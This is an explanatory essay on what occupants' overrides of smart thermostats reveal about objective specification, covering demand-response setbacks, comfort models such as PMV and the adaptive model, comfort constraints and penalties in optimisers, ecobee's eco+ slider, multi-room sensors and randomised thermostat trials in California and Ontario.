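# What Occupant Overrides of Thermostats and Building Controls Reveal About Specifying Objectives

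## What building controllers optimise and what counts as an override

Automatic controls run much of the heating, cooling, lighting and shading in modern buildings. A thermostat switches an air conditioner on and off to keep a room near a chosen temperature, a motor lowers a blind when the sun strikes a window, and a central computer sets the output of an office tower's cooling plant. Each system operates to meet a target that somebody specified in advance, and many let occupants overrule it with a dial, wall switch or phone app, for example. An override is a person's manual change to a setting that an automated system has selected or is carrying out.

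For an electricity company, an override usually means a lost saving. Overrides also bear on the more general problem of how to write down what people want in terms a machine can follow. A written target can be wrong for years without anyone noticing, but an override at least shows that a person wanted a different setting on one occasion.

### A hot afternoon in one home

Imagine a house on a day of extreme heat. Its thermostat follows a schedule, which stores setpoints in advance for different times of day. A setpoint is the temperature that a person or a program tells the thermostat to reach or hold. The thermostat maker ecobee ships its devices with schedules named Home, Sleep and Away. In this house, Away sets cooling to 80°F (27°C) until 4 p.m., when Home lowers the setpoint to 75°F (24°C). These setpoints are realistic. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues,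 2026) analysed nine years of records from 1,263 California households with ecobee devices. Among the households that had added their own schedules, cooling setpoints were about 79–80°F for absences and mostly 75–77°F for hours at home.

In the early afternoon, a utility messages the residents of a house to say that demand for electricity is climbing and that it will adjust their thermostat to reduce demand unless they decline. At 5 p.m. a demand-response event begins, a period of some hours in which a utility or its agent cuts electricity use. FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), an annual report by the staff of the US energy regulator, defines demand response more broadly, as a change from customers' normal consumption in response to changing prices, or to payments for using less when power is expensive or the grid is under strain. In this house the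 utility changes the thermostat setting itself instead of asking the residents to do it, which is called direct load control.

The change is a setback, an automatic shift of the setpoint to save energy, up when cooling and down when heating. Here it raises the setpoint by 4°F to 79°F (26°C). Four degrees is the default response to a demand-response signal in California's technical specification, according to Energy Code Ace's *Appendix JA5 Technical Specifications For Occupant Controlled Smart Thermostats*. The timing follows a real event described by WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station, in which New England utilities alerted their customers, allowed them to opt out, and then had smart thermostats let homes warm by a few degrees between 5 and 8 p.m.

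At first the residents feel nothing. The air is still at 75°F, well below the new setpoint, so the air conditioner stays off while heat leaks in through the roof and windows. Much of the saving comes from this period. By 6:10 p.m. the living room has reached 78°F, and a resident overrides the new setpoint by lowering it to 73°F. The air conditioner starts at once and has five degrees to make up, so for a while near the peak, the house may well draw more power than it would have without the event.

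How long the new setting lasts depends on the device and the rules it follows. The 2016 edition of California's code, reproduced in Energy Code Ace's *JA5.3 Functional Descriptions*, requires the thermostat to return to normal when the event ends, either to the setpoint scheduled for that moment or to a manual setpoint in force just before the event. Under that rule, the resident's 73°F lapses at 8 p.m. and the house goes back to 75°F. A hold is an override that lasts for a long or indefinite time instead of lapsing at the next scheduled change. Manufacturers implement holds differently, and slides for a meeting on connected thermostats under ENERGY STAR, the US government's efficiency label, left open whether a demand-response event should still take effect while a hold is on.

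A resident who cancels the setback at 3 p.m., after the message but before the event, has overridden a setting the system had already chosen. These advance opt-outs should be counted separately because the resident is acting on expected discomfort rather than felt heat. Rewriting the stored schedule is reprogramming rather than an override, because it changes the standing instruction. Opening a window or switching on a fan may express the same discontent, but it doesn't change a setting or appear in the thermostat's records.

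Policy as well as engineering determines whether a resident can intervene. California's 2016 text lets an occupant choose any setpoint at any time, including during events, and the California Energy Commission's *Appendix JA5* (2022) keeps the occupant's override as an exception to the automatic response. ENERGY STAR's *Smart Thermostats Key Product Criteria* require certified devices to work with utility programmes and to let consumers refuse requests. Some manufacturers also want to preserve this choice, for commercial reasons. In Inside Climate News' *Smart Thermostats Will Soon Come to the Rescue During Heatwaves*, Tamara Dzubay of ecobee said the company does not join programmes that prevent customers from opting out.

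### Following a target and choosing one

The thermostat in this house compares the air temperature with the setpoint and switches the air conditioner on or off. A thermostat with a schedule does the same, but also uses a clock to change the setpoint. Neither has any information about why the setpoint is 75°F, and neither weighs it against anything else.

An optimiser is software that chooses a thermostat's setpoints to cut energy use or cost. It often runs on a company's servers rather than in the device. One household can have both a thermostat and an optimiser, and an evaluator has to distinguish between them. The smart-thermostat protocol of *The Uniform Methods Project*, a US series on measuring energy savings, treats optimisation programmes as separate from the thermostat, with savings beyond those from installing the device. The protocol also notes that manufacturers can update the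 software over the internet after installation. The rule that produces the setpoints can therefore change without any visible change to the thermostat.

The largest American example is Energy Shift, a service of the California company Renew Home, which works mainly with Google Nest thermostats. Households that opt in let the company adjust their temperatures throughout the day to avoid expensive hours or use cleaner electricity. In slides for a California policy meeting, Renew Home (2026) described shifts of 0.5–2°F lasting one to two hours, compared with 3–4°F for three to four hours in traditional utility programmes. *As utility costs rise, can 'background' smart thermostats offer relief?* (St. John, 2026) reports that Energy Shift still cut peak load by an average of about 1.1 kilowatts per home across about 28,500 homes during six test events in and around Phoenix, compared with about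 1.3 kilowatts per thermostat in the local utility's own demand-response programme.

Millions of homes now have such arrangements. Everyday Electric (2026), formerly Renew Home, put its capacity in October 2026 at more than 6 gigawatts, including vehicles, solar panels and batteries as well as thermostats. Parks Associates' *Next-Gen Demand Response* (2025), a market-research paper, reports smart thermostats in 16% of US internet households. The firm's figures for the share of US households in any demand-response programme disagree. *Study shows how utilities can expand demand response programs* put it at 13% in February 2026, and *Demand Response for All* (2026) put it at 10% in June. The latest official count, from FERC, is 10.6 million customers in 2023 across all incentive-based retail programmes, including those that don't use thermostats.

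### Written objectives and the people behind them

Objective specification means writing down what an automated system should pursue and which limits it must respect. A resident does most of this for a plain thermostat by picking a number, but a designer does most of it for an optimiser, where the resident's number is one input among several. For example, the designer might set the optimiser to spend as little as possible on electricity between noon and midnight while keeping the indoor air between 72°F and 79°F. The temperature range is a comfort constraint, a limit the controller may not cross. The designer could replace it with a comfort penalty, which scores discomfort so that the controller can trade it against energy or money. Both methods require someone to express comfort as a number.

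Neither version includes what the residents care about, which is roughly to feel well at home without paying too much for it. Both rely on proxy objectives, measurable targets used in place of what people want. In the imagined house, air temperature at the thermostat stands in for the comfort of people who may be in another room, in the sun or at the stove. The time of day stands in for whether anyone is home. An offset of 4°F for three hours stands in for how much discomfort a household will accept for the money on offer. In a programme that Illinois regulators approved in June 2026, that money comes to about $60 a year for most households, according to Inside Climate News.

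Proxies like these can work well on most days and fail on particular ones, and some households try to patch them. The owners whom Méndez and colleagues studied had added 514 schedule names to the three defaults, Home, Sleep and Away. The new names included "yoga", "movie time", "69ish" and "puppy", which was presumably for keeping the house at a certain temperature for a dog. The largest group in the sample, 63% of households, used only the factory schedules, and their setpoints did not drift from year to year. The researchers took this as a sign that these households configured the thermostat at installation and did not reconfigure it afterwards. The defaults may suit them, but it is equally possible that they put up with the defaults or correct them by hand when it matters.

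Designers also have to decide whose wishes the objective should include. The occupant in the living room wants to be cool now. The bill payer, who may be a parent or a landlord, wants a smaller bill next month. Other members of the household share the setpoint and may be cold at 73°F. In an office, a building operator is responsible for energy costs and for handling complaints from several hundred people. The device maker needs customers to keep using the product, and may also earn money by supplying flexible demand to utilities.

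The utility has to protect the grid, and the stakes can be large. On 11 August 2025, after the loss of a substation near Baltimore, the grid operator PJM and the local utility cut load by 230 megawatts through demand response. According to PJM, as reported by FERC, this and a voltage reduction limited a potential 1,200-megawatt blackout to 20 megawatts for 28 minutes. An occupant who overrides on such an evening gets a cooler room, while other people bear almost all of the harm.

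Consent does not settle these differences, because the person who agreed to the programme may not be the person who feels the heat. Some manufacturers ask at installation whether the buyer would join programmes that benefit the grid. Advanced Energy United's *How Illinois is Unlocking Access to Significant VPP Capacity* explains that, in Illinois, those manufacturers can later enrol the buyers who said yes and adjust their thermostats without a separate sign-up. The Government of British Columbia (2026) announced free smart thermostats for homes with electric baseboard heating. These thermostats arrive already enrolled in the utility's peak-saving programme. A tenant, a guest or a teenager in such a home may first learn of the objective when the room gets warm.

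### Four causes of an override

In the imagined house, the thermostat's log has one new entry, a change in the cooling setpoint from 79°F to 73°F at 6:10 p.m. At least four explanations fit it. The classification below is a working one, not an established taxonomy.

- A missing or misweighted preference: a baby sleeps upstairs, where the air is always warmer than at the thermostat, and nothing in the objective reflects that.
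- A changed preference: the resident accepts 79°F on an ordinary evening, but tonight there are guests for dinner.
- A conflicting interest: the resident understands the event perfectly well and prefers a cool room to a relieved grid.
- A mistake: the resident sets 73°F in the belief that a lower number cools the room faster, which with an ordinary single-speed air conditioner it does not.

Each cause calls for a different response. If the cause is the baby's room, the designer should change the objective, perhaps by adding a sensor upstairs. The dinner needs only an easy override that lapses afterwards. A conflict of interest calls for payment, rules or negotiation, because a better model of the resident's comfort won't remove it. If the 73°F setting was a mistake, the resident needs a clearer display, and a system that treated the setting as a true wish would learn a preference the resident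 doesn't have.

The boundary between a missing and a changed preference is the least firm of these. If the household has guests every Friday, the designer could have written Fridays into the objective, so the override exposes an omission. If the guests came unannounced, the designer could not have specified the date in advance, though the objective could have allowed for surprises. *The Uniform Methods Project* lists weather, thermal comfort, energy prices and preferences for efficiency as reasons for users to adjust their settings over time, and most of these could involve either a missing or a changed preference. Several causes can also combine in one override, since a resident may be too warm, indifferent to the grid and wrong about how the air conditioner works.

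### The override as evidence

Even so, an override is unusual evidence because it captures a person's disagreement with an automated system while the system is running. The device records the time, the setting in force and the setting the person chose instead. In surveys, by contrast, people have to recall or imagine their discomfort. Complaints to a building manager may arrive days late and not mention a temperature, and a monthly bill combines thousands of decisions into one total. Ecobee's data-donation programme, which supplied the records for Méndez and colleagues, also stores setpoints, indoor temperature, humidity and equipment running time every five minutes, so researchers can see the conditions in the house when somebody intervened. Since the person had to get up or open an app, an override also suggests that they cared enough about the change to make that effort.

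Override records don't include the reason for an override, and often don't identify the person who made it. The absence of an override is even harder to interpret. A setback that nobody overrides may have suited everyone, or the residents may have been out, asleep, unaware of the event or unable to work the app. Optimisers may also make changes too small for residents to notice. St. John quotes Tyson Brown of Renew Home, who describes the goal of the company's daily adjustments as being "imperceptible". If the company succeeds, residents will rarely override the adjustments because they won't notice them, so the lack of overrides is little evidence of whether residents share the aim behind them.

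An override rate can be the share of events, devices or days with an override, and the choice can change the result severalfold. Suppose 100 homes, each with one device, go through ten events in a summer, and 20 of them override once each. The override rate is 20% of devices but 2% of the 1,000 device-events. If the overrides are spread evenly across the ten events, the rate is 100% of events, because each event has two overrides.

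## How designers turn comfort into numbers

How warm a person feels depends on more than the air temperature a thermostat measures. Sun through a window, a draught, a thick jumper or a flight of stairs can change it while the air stays at 75°F. *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (2022) quotes the definition of thermal comfort as a "condition of the mind" from ASHRAE, the American engineering society behind the comfort standard, Standard 55. No controller can measure a condition of the mind, so designers replace it with a quantity they can calculate.

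### Predicted mean vote

The most widely used quantity is the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed in 1970. He based it on experiments in climate chambers, where researchers control the temperature, humidity and air movement. The 1,396 subjects were mainly college-age students.

PMV has six inputs. Four describe the surroundings: air temperature, the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity. Two describe the person: how well their clothes insulate them, and how much heat their body produces, which depends mostly on what they are doing. The model estimates the difference between how fast the body produces heat and how fast it loses it, then converts that difference into a vote on a seven-point scale, where −3 means cold, −2 cool, −1 slightly cool, 0 neutral, +1 slightly warm, +2 warm and +3 hot. The result can be a fraction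 such as 0.5 because it is the average vote of a large group in those conditions.

A second formula turns PMV into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD), the share of the group that will be unhappy with the temperature:

PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

At a PMV of 0, the exponent is 0 and its exponential is 1, so PPD is 100 − 95, or 5%. At a PMV of 0.5, the exponent is −0.0021 − 0.0545, or about −0.057. Its exponential is 0.945, so PPD is 100 − 89.8, or about 10%. PPD rises to 26% at a PMV of 1 and 77% at a PMV of 2. Because PMV appears only in even powers, negative values, which mean the group is too cold, give the same percentages as positive ones.

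Standard 55 recommends a PMV between −0.5 and 0.5. In an office of 300 people at the edge of that range, the formula predicts about 30 dissatisfied occupants even when the controller works perfectly. If one of them overrides the setting, they are acting on a preference that the designer knowingly left unmet to suit the others.

PPD also assumes that everyone who votes +2 or higher, or −2 or lower, is dissatisfied. Fanger did not use people's own reports of dissatisfaction. A person who feels warm and likes it therefore counts as dissatisfied, while someone who feels neutral but would rather be cool counts as satisfied.

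### How well PMV matches what people feel

*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) tested both formulas on the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, which holds about 107,000 records from more than 50 field studies in real buildings. Nearly 57,000 of the records contained both a person's vote and a PMV for the same conditions. When the researchers sorted the predictions and votes into the seven categories, PMV matched the vote 34% of the time overall and only 25% in homes. The average error was about one point on the scale, and PMV explained 8% of the variation in the votes.

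About 41% of those votes were neutral, so predicting "neutral" every time, without using any of the six inputs, would have matched more votes than PMV did.

PMV also overstated discomfort at the extremes. When it predicted cold or hot, the average occupant felt only slightly cool or slightly warm. Predictions of "cold" were right 7% of the time, which is worse than picking at random from the seven categories. A building manager who trusts the model will therefore tend to hold the temperature in a narrower range than occupants need, and pay for the extra heating and cooling.

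Fanger built PMV for groups, so its defenders can fairly say that it shouldn't be expected to predict one person's vote. But *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) points out that designers also apply it to single occupants, such as a person in a private office. Cheung and colleagues also checked group averages and found that the mean vote rose by only about 0.4 points for each one-point rise in PMV.

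PPD did no better when Cheung and colleagues calculated it from PMV. Where PMV predicted a neutral sensation, PPD should be about 5%, but people called the temperature unacceptable in about a quarter of votes. Where PMV predicted cool or cold, people called the temperature acceptable in close to three-quarters of votes. When the researchers used people's actual sensation votes instead of PMV, PPD fitted well near neutral, so most of the error came from predicting sensation. Cheung and colleagues report that ASHRAE dropped PPD from the 2017 edition of Standard 55 because it was only weakly related to observed dissatisfaction.

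Some of this error comes from the inputs, because field researchers have to estimate clothing and activity, and their sensors are imperfect. A designer who wants to run a building on PMV has the same problem, usually with worse instruments. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models*, which used 41,977 records from China, found similar accuracy, with 41% in air-conditioned buildings and 32% in buildings running without heating or cooling.

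A controller can still keep most people near neutral with PMV. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) tested three ways of combining occupants' PMVs to control a shared room. On average, 53–60% of votes were exactly neutral and 86–98% were within one point of neutral. That is a modest gain, because 77% of the votes that Cheung and colleagues analysed, across all kinds of control, were also within one point. In one scenario, a participant near the air outlet felt warmer than another with the same clothing and activity.

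In buildings with windows that open and no air conditioning, people feel neutral at higher indoor temperatures in summer and lower ones in winter than PMV predicts, because they change their clothes, open windows, get used to the season and expect less. The adaptive comfort model therefore replaces PMV's six inputs with the recent average outdoor temperature. In Standard 55, the comfortable indoor temperature in degrees Celsius is roughly 17.8 plus 0.31 times that average. This gives about 22.5°C (72°F) when the outdoor average is 15°C and 25.6°C (78°F) when it is 25°C.

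Like PMV, the adaptive model averages over people. *Cohort comfort models* (2022) notes that the model applies only to naturally conditioned buildings, so a designer cannot simply use it to justify a warm setpoint in a sealed office. Cheung and colleagues cite evidence that people are more dissatisfied when they cannot open a window or adjust anything, so 78°F may be acceptable partly because occupants can change it. Newer personal comfort models avoid averaging over people, but researchers must fit each one to feedback from a single occupant.

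### A limit or a price

Once designers have a measure of comfort, they can put it into an optimiser as a limit or as a price. Model-predictive control is the classic setting for the limit. The controller uses a model of the building to predict indoor temperatures over the next several hours, works out the cheapest plan, carries out the first step and then plans again with fresh measurements. With comfort as a constraint, the problem at each step is:

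minimise the sum of pₜ × Eₜ, subject to Tmin ≤ Tₜ ≤ Tmax whenever the building is occupied

Here pₜ is the price of electricity in period t, Eₜ is the electricity used and Tₜ is the predicted indoor temperature. A designer can also limit PMV instead of temperature, for example to the range from −0.5 to 0.5.

In this formula every temperature inside the range is equally good. If the range is 72–79°F, a controller that minimises cooling costs will let the house drift to 79°F on a hot afternoon and keep it there, because holding 75°F would cost more and count as no more comfortable. The designer may have meant 79°F as the worst acceptable case, but the optimiser makes it the usual afternoon temperature. If a resident overrides the controller at 78.5°F, the fault is in the range, since the controller stayed within it.

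Some limits protect things other than comfort. Google's Nest thermostats use energy-saving Eco Temperatures, which let the house get warmer or cooler than usual. Google's *Learn about Eco Temperatures, Eco when away & how to change settings* explains that users can switch these limits off, and that the system then stays off in Eco mode until the home reaches a separate Safety Temperature. Google also reminds users to choose two temperatures that suit people, pets and plants and won't freeze the pipes.

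A comfort penalty allows the controller to cross the line at a price. Designers of reinforcement-learning controllers, which learn from experience or simulation which actions earn the highest score, commonly write the score in a form like this:

rewardₜ = −pₜ × Eₜ − λ × Dₜ

Dₜ is the discomfort in period t, such as the number of degrees outside the preferred range, and λ (lambda) is the price of discomfort. In summer, a higher λ makes the house cooler but more expensive to run. A strict limit can be impossible to meet when the air conditioner is too small for a heatwave, so designers sometimes combine the two methods by replacing the limit with a very high price for exceeding it.

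*A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller called CLUE that weighs energy use against comfort. CLUE first learns from past data to predict how a building responds to its heating and cooling setpoints, and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It then generates many possible sequences of settings and discards those whose first step has too uncertain an outcome. It ranks the rest by predicted energy use and comfort violations, with an adjustment for uncertainty, and carries out the first step of the best one. If no sequences remain, it uses a simple default rule.

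In simulations of a five-zone office in three cities, CLUE reduced comfort violations by an average of 12% compared with similar learning controllers, while using about the same energy. It needed seven days of training data rather than hundreds. These are real gains in control, but the researchers defined what counted as a violation, and the simulation had no occupants who could show disagreement by overriding the controller.

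### What discomfort costs in one afternoon

To use a penalty, a designer needs a unit of discomfort. A common one is the degree-hour, one degree away from the preferred temperature for one hour. *Unmasking the role of remote sensors in comfort, energy, and demand response* (Mulayim, Severnini and Bergés, 2024) describes the degree-hour criterion in ISO 7730, an international comfort standard, as easy to apply without much knowledge of the occupants.

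Suppose a controller can raise a cooling setpoint by 3°F for four hours, and that this saves 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity at $0.30 each, or $1.20. If the house is 3°F too warm for the whole period, the discomfort is 3 × 4, or 12 degree-hours. With a linear penalty of λ dollars per degree-hour, the controller raises the setpoint whenever 12λ is less than $1.20, which means λ is below $0.10. For example, it raises the setpoint when λ is $0.05 and the penalty is $0.60, but not when λ is $0.20 and the penalty is $2.40.

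A linear penalty gives the same score to 1°F for twelve hours, 3°F for four hours and 6°F for two hours, since each comes to 12 degree-hours. Most people would probably find the last by far the worst. A quadratic penalty squares the degrees before multiplying by the hours, so the three cases score 12, 36 and 72. The 3°F change now breaks even at $1.20 ÷ 36, or about 3.3 cents per squared degree-hour.

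The quadratic form also changes how far the controller raises the setpoint. Suppose each additional degree saves $0.10 per hour. With a linear penalty, the controller raises the setpoint until it meets some other limit if the penalty is below $0.10, and does nothing if it is above. With a quadratic penalty at 3.3 cents, the best increase is 1.5°F, which over four hours saves $0.60 and costs $0.30 in discomfort, for a net gain of $0.30. An increase of 3°F has no net gain. A designer who believes that discomfort grows faster than temperature therefore has a reason to prefer small shifts like those in Renew Home's Energy Shift service.

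Now suppose nobody is home. The discomfort is zero, and the controller should take the $1.20 at any λ, subject to whatever limits protect a pet or the building. For this the controller has to detect that the house is empty. The same problem arises for researchers who measure discomfort afterwards. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, calculated it for each hour in Ontario homes with ecobee thermostats as:

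discomfort = average of |T − T*| over the hour × M

T is the measured indoor temperature and T* is the household's preferred temperature. M is 1 if a sensor detected any motion in the home during that hour, and 0 if not. A household that prefers 72°F and spends an hour at 74°F has a discomfort of 2 degrees. A 6-degree deviation that lasts ten minutes, with no deviation for the rest of the hour, averages only 1 degree over the hour, so the researchers also recorded the largest deviation in each hour.

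Both T* and M are proxies. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2024, online appendix) calculated T* as each household's average setpoint at the same hour and weekday in July 2019, before the change they were studying. If the setpoints at 3 p.m. on four Tuesdays were 73, 74, 74 and 73°F, the preferred temperature was 73.5°F. Using earlier setpoints avoids mistaking the software's choices for the resident's. It still assumes that past setpoints express a preference, which is doubtful for households that never change the factory schedule, like most of those that Méndez and colleagues studied.

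The calculation can be wrong in several ways when a resident is sick. For someone frail or feverish, the price of discomfort may be $0.50 per degree-hour, so the 12 degree-hours cost $6 rather than the few cents or dollars the designer assumed. Someone with chills may want the house warmer, so the formula counts the setback as discomfort even though it brings the temperature closer to what they want. And someone asleep in a bedroom without a sensor may not set off a motion detector for hours, so M is 0 and the formula assigns no cost to their discomfort.

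An override would correct the temperature in any of these cases if the resident could reach the thermostat or an app. But the log would not show whether λ was too low, T* had changed or M was wrong, and a designer would need to fix a different part of the formula in each case.

### The eco+ slider

Residents set their own balance of comfort and savings in eco+, a set of thermostat software features that ecobee released across North America in 2019. The software adapts its adjustments to that stated preference and to how quickly the home heats and cools, according to Demand Side Analytics' *eco+ Thermostat Optimization Pilot* (2020), an evaluation for ecobee.

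Users set the balance with a slider from 1 to 5, with a default of 4. The slider is mainly used in the feature for time-of-use prices, under which electricity costs more at busy hours. Before the expensive period, eco+ lowers the setpoint to precool the house. During the expensive period, it applies a setback. In an example from Blonz and colleagues, a household has a setpoint of 72°F between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., which eco+ might raise by 1 to 4°F. Level 1 turned off both precooling and setbacks in this feature, and higher levels made them progressively larger. In the Ontario experiment, households overrode the feature infrequently.

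The slider also controls precooling and setbacks during demand-response events, for households that enrol in a utility programme through eco+. Ecobee's *Top 5 reasons to take advantage of community energy savings* describes these as adjustments of 1–4°F that last no more than a few hours, a handful of times a year. Ecobee presented the design as an answer to utilities that imposed harsh setbacks or cut power completely. "We don't think people should ever be uncomfortable in their homes," said Chris Carradine, an ecobee executive, in ecobee's *How eco+ is Maximizing Energy Efficiency In Over One Million Homes* (2020). Taken literally, that would make comfort a constraint, but the slider sets how much comfort a household will give up for savings.

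The slider doesn't show the price in units that residents can check, so a household moving from 3 to 4 can't tell how many cents it will save for each degree-hour. In 2019, the same number also affected how soon a feature called Smart Away let the temperature move 1 to 4°F from the preferred setpoint when the sensors detected no motion during a scheduled Home period. Blonz and colleagues report that the wait was two hours at level 1 and one hour at level 5. A resident who accepts large setbacks at expensive hours but often reads quietly on the sofa might want level 5 for the first purpose and level 1 for the second. Residents can switch individual features off, but they can't set a different level for each one.

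The default makes the slider setting weaker evidence of what people want. Mulayim and colleagues found that 44.9% of eco+ participants in a large set of ecobee records had chosen, or kept, a level that allowed 4°F of precooling and a 2°F setback. They interpreted the distribution of levels as showing considerable willingness to adapt. In the Ontario data, however, 664 of 1,151 thermostats began at the default of 4. If the 44.9% were also at the default, many of them may never have considered which level they wanted.

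Eco+ has a feature that adjusts for humidity, which, like air temperature, is one of Fanger's six inputs. On days more humid than the average of the previous ten, the thermostat cools for longer, because 72°F feels warmer in humid air. Ecobee's *Save more on your energy bill, automatically* lists this feature alongside one that suggests schedule changes and a newer one that pauses heating or cooling when a door or window stays open. The software still doesn't measure sunlight on a resident's chair, air speed or what anyone is wearing.

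### One sensor for several rooms

Even a perfect comfort formula depends on where the designer puts the sensor. Most American houses have a single heating and cooling zone, controlled by one temperature probe at the thermostat, because equipment for several zones costs more. Mulayim and colleagues studied homes with extra ecobee sensors to find out how well that probe's reading represents the temperature in other rooms.

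The researchers measured how long each room took to warm by 2°F in up to 100 houses, each with five extra sensors. They used summer afternoons when it was hotter outside than in and the cooling had been off for at least an hour, as it would be early in a setback. On average, the fastest room in a house took 28 minutes, the room with the thermostat 47 minutes and the slowest room 80 minutes. Houses also differed widely. In one ten-room house in Pittsburgh, where they simulated a demand-response event while nobody was home, a room with large windows warmed by 2°F in about 15 minutes, while another stayed within 2°F for eight hours.

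In the same sample of houses, the room that warmed most gained 4.3°F on average, compared with 2.9°F at the thermostat. If that ratio applied to the imagined 3°F change, the warmest room would be about 4.4°F too warm, which over four hours is nearly 18 degree-hours instead of 12. At $0.09 per degree-hour, the discomfort would cost $1.08 at the thermostat, so the controller would raise the setpoint to save $1.20. In the warmest room the discomfort would cost about $1.60, and the same rule would leave the setpoint alone. An override from that room would point to a missing temperature measurement there, even if λ was right.

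The researchers also looked for causes and report that 96% of the houses they could analyse had at least one room with high solar gain, meaning it took in more heat from the sun and other sources than the rest of the rooms. This figure is less striking than it looks because they flagged any room more than one standard deviation above its house's average. With only six readings per house, one room will often be that far above average even when the differences are small. The warming times are better evidence because they measure the gap directly.

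Remote sensors can reduce the problem by letting the thermostat use the average of several rooms instead of its own reading. About two-thirds of the 112,983 ecobee homes in Mulayim and colleagues' records had at least one. In the Pittsburgh house, averaging improved the researchers' comfort index by 45%, excluding the basement. It also left the thermostat's own location about 6°F below the setpoint, so part of the house was overcooled to make the upper floors comfortable. Across the houses with five extra sensors, the hottest room in the cooling season was still about 2.5°F above the average, and the coldest was about 2.6°F below it.

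More sensors also seem to increase energy use. For each degree of outdoor heat, cooling rose 17.8% more in homes with five extra sensors than in homes with none, although households that buy more sensors may differ in other ways. Rooms in the house are at different temperatures, but one air conditioner serves them all. If a sensor shows that the baby's room is too hot, the controller can cool it only by cooling the other rooms too.

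### Why designers keep the crude measures

Designers still have good reasons to use air temperature, starting with cost. A temperature sensor is cheap and needs little attention, while a full PMV calculation requires instruments for air speed and radiant heat, and a way to find out what people are wearing and doing. The extra inputs may not help. Cheung and colleagues built a simple model that used only air temperature and predicted the votes in their database more accurately than PMV did. The model had an advantage because they developed it on that same database, but the result still counts against the idea that more inputs automatically make a better measure of comfort. Cost also explains other simple triggers, such as the fixed light levels at which some automated blinds close.

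Occupancy proxies follow the same logic. Emerson's *Features and Controls*, a page about the company's Sensi thermostats, describes a setting that uses a resident's phone location to decide whether anyone is home and applies a 3-degree setback when the phone is away. The setting costs almost nothing because the resident already owns the phone. It fails when the phone's owner goes out and a grandparent stays home, but a system that reliably counted the people in every room would be more expensive and more intrusive.

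Complicated controllers also need a model of each building. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that modelling takes up to 75% of the resources needed to install model-predictive control. Learning by trial and error avoids the modelling but can require about 500,000 time steps, or 5,200 days of operation, before it performs well. That is about 14 years, which is too long for a household. CLUE needs far less data, but it still keeps a simple default rule as a backup.

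A second reason is that people can check a temperature. If a utility promises to raise setpoints by no more than 4°F for three hours, a resident can read the thermostat and a regulator can inspect the log. A promise to keep PMV below 0.5 would be much harder to enforce, because PMV depends on assumptions about clothing and activity. An engineer could bring a warm room back within the limit just by assuming that the occupants wear lighter shirts.

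Equipment safety is the third reason. Thermostats commonly wait a few minutes before restarting an air conditioner, since rapid restarts can damage the compressor. This delay should be a fixed limit, because a designer would not want an optimiser to trade it against a resident's comfort, even with a heavy penalty for shortening it. Attempts to improve comfort can also put equipment at risk. Motorised vents that close off cool rooms are meant to even out temperatures, but Mulayim and colleagues cite research showing that closing vents can build up enough pressure to damage ducts and motors, and can make ducts leak.

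These arguments support simple measurements and firm limits, but they offer much less support for a hidden rule for choosing the setpoint. Ecobee's algorithm is proprietary. Even Blonz and colleagues, who ran their experiment in partnership with the company, could give only their "best attempt" at describing how its features worked in the summer of 2019.

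## Randomised trials of smart thermostats

Companies sell smart thermostats partly on the savings their software should bring. According to the journalist Quaglia, brands claim savings of up to 26% on heating and cooling bills, while the US Environmental Protection Agency estimates about 8%. Comparing owners with non-owners can't show how much the thermostats save, because people who buy one may already use energy differently. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets a device or feature. The groups should then be alike in other respects, so a later difference in energy use is probably due to the device or feature.

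Two randomised trials of smart thermostats appear to contradict each other. In California, free smart thermostats had no detectable effect on energy use, which the researchers attributed to residents overriding them. In Ontario, a software feature sharply reduced air conditioning during hours when electricity was expensive, and residents seldom overrode it.

### A free thermostat in California

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, recruited 1,385 households at places such as malls, markets and festivals between July 2012 and February 2013. All the volunteers owned their homes and had central air conditioning, a smartphone and fast internet. The researchers offered about half of them a free Honeywell thermostat with professional installation, and the others kept their existing thermostats. Of the households offered the device, 73% had it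 installed, 19% declined, and the rest had problems such as incompatible equipment.

The system had most of the features a designer could have used in 2012 to encourage people to save energy. Residents could program a schedule for each day of the week and change the setting from a phone. The app, from the energy-software company Opower, compared their setpoints with those of similar households. If a resident overrode the schedule in a way that saved energy, the software asked whether to make the change permanent.

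Over 18 months of meter readings, the thermostat reduced electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and increased gas use by an estimated 1.70%, but neither effect was statistically significant. Engineering estimates for Californian homes like these had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas.

The trial is much stronger evidence against the gas prediction than against the electricity one. Electricity use fell by an estimated 0.001 kilowatt-hours per hour, against average use of 1.14, with a standard error of 0.022. A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, and two of them on either side of the estimate give roughly the usual 95% range. For electricity, that range runs from a saving of 3.9% to an increase of 3.7%, which easily includes the predicted saving of 1.3%. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed estimate rejects the electricity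 prediction, but the standard error in their table doesn't support that. For gas, the range runs from a saving of 2.2% to an increase of 5.6%, which excludes the predicted saving of 4.0%.

The researchers also looked for savings in particular weather, on particular days, at particular hours and when wholesale electricity was expensive, but found almost none. The main exception was 18 days on which the local utility, PG&E, asked customers to conserve electricity between 2 and 7 p.m. On those days the thermostat cut electricity use by 4.0% overall and by 4.2% in the requested hours. The thermostat had no detectable effect during 173 hourly alerts from the state's grid operator.

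With so many subgroups, a few will look significant by chance, so the result for the 18 days needs some caution. The researchers suggest that PG&E's alerts may have reached people more reliably or made a stronger impression, but leave the question open. The timing also doesn't match the peak hours exactly, as households with the thermostat seem to have cut their use before those hours began and raised it again before they ended.

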